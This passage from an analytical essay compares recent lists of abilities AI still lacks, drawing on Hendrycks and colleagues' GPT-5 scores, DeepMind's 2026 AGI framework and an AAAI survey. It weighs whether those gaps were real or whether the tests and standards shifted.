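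The most recent of these lists comes from Google DeepMind. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) described ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, that they think a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, but they haven't yet scored any system.

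| Older item | GPT-5's points from Hendrycks and colleagues | Gaps in The Decoder's account of AAAI's panel | Place in Burnell and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2 of 2 | A deeper understanding of physical reality | World knowledge |
| Learning from few examples | 2 of 4 for finding a rule; 0 of 1 for adapting to feedback | Not mentioned | Learning |
| Causal and predictive models | No separate entry | Causal reasoning | Causal knowledge and intuitive physics, within world knowledge |
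| Long tasks | 1 of 1 for planning | Long-term planning | Planning, within executive functions |
| Control over one's own thinking | No separate entry | Not mentioned | Metacognition |
| Continual learning | 0 of 10 | Continual learning | Learning and memory |
| Dexterity | Left out on purpose | Interaction with the real world | Motor control, within generation |

Researchers still discuss most of the older items, though not all of them are still missing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4 full marks for common sense, which they illustrated with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. They classed noticing a physically impossible event in a video as vision, where GPT-5 did much worse. This fits evidence from other tests that machines show much more common sense when working with words than when interpreting what they see.

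AAAI's chapter on robots makes a stronger claim. It argues that texts leave out the mundane knowledge people share and that an agent can get the common sense it needs only by interacting with the world. GPT-4's full marks are evidence against this claim when it is applied to answering questions, because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't see images. The claim is more plausible for a robot that has to act, and dexterity is still unsolved.

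Continual learning rose the most. Hendrycks and colleagues called long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They described long prompts as an expensive workaround that fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about their results, argues that nobody can forecast when AI will gain an ability on which it scores zero and shows no trend. But that score is partly a result of the test, because the experiment with selected memory slots showed measurable progress.

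Some entries are new. None of the ten older lists had a separate entry for recalling facts without inventing them, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero out of four on it. Marcus's complaint that deep learning couldn't be fully trusted comes closest, but his examples were mostly misread images. Hendrycks and colleagues also test rhythm and musical judgement. Burnell and colleagues added forgetting outdated information and *prospective memory*, which means remembering to do something later, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. Invented facts became an obvious problem once millions of people were asking chatbots questions, and prospective memory matters more for agents that work for days. Both additions support the view that researchers list the failures that are visible at the time.

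These lists are not fully independent of the older ones. Marcus is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, Brooks and Russell sat on AAAI's panel, and Matthew Botvinick co-wrote both DeepMind's 2017 list and its 2026 list. The later authors also knew which gaps had narrowed. Ranking the gaps by how many of these authors named them would put continual learning near the top and match difficulty rather well, but the ranking would mostly reflect how well they had observed the recent past.

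The later authors and survey respondents still disagree about what it would take to close the gaps. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of those who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. By contrast, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reviews a similar list of missing abilities and concludes that existing or known techniques are on track to produce broadly above-human intelligence.

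*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests testing whether the next, larger models can handle unfamiliar reasoning problems, causal inference, and long, multi-step problems. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before much of the relevant evidence was available. GPT-5 had not been released, and agents could not yet finish software tasks that take people days.

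### Were the tests too easy, or did the standard move?

A sceptic can object that any item graded as met has passed only a *proxy*, a test that stands in for the ability. AAAI's report warns that benchmark results may not carry over to new settings, and that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Burnell and colleagues add that a score can mislead if the test doesn't isolate the ability or if the system has already seen the answers. They also found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition.

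How well AI systems do at planning depends heavily on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for planning, with the example task of arranging a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights. In the same year, AAAI's panel concluded that AI systems struggled with long-term planning. These judgements can both be right, because a system that solves a puzzle with a few fixed conditions may still struggle to plan a project that lasts months.

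Compositional structure is open to the same objection, because mastering a small artificial language doesn't prove that a machine can recombine everything people can. If we change this item's rating to partly met, none of the eleven items is met. Every shuffle of the cards then gives the same table, the probability is 100%, and we can't learn anything from the comparison about how votes relate to difficulty.

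An optimist can reply that researchers raised the standard after machines had met it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". If only the list authors' own tests count, every partly met item becomes met, so all three widely shared items are met, compared with six of the other eight. The widely shared items would then look easier, although three items picked at random from the eleven would all be met 51% of the time. This count is slightly too generous to the learning item, since the Frostbite challenge is still open. If the learning item is counted as unmet, two of the three widely shared items are met (67%), compared with 75% of the rest.

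The reply is fair for some items but not for all. Hofstadter's doubts about the Winograd sentences, for example, came years before programs solved them. One remedy is to fix the standard in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the list of ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues with doing this, because nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. But Hendrycks and colleagues let evaluators use the best tests available when they assess a system, so the tests can still become harder while the abilities stay the same.

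Comparing machines with ordinary adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose, is a better safeguard. If most adults pass a later test, it hasn't raised the standard above human level. Common sense would remain partly met under this rule, because people scored over 90% on the harder tests of physics and everyday scenes that machines failed. Programming would probably count as met, since few adults could write the code that runs OpenAI's models. None of the three widely shared items would then be met, compared with two of the other eight. If the two met items were chosen at random from all eleven, neither would be a widely shared item 51% of the time.
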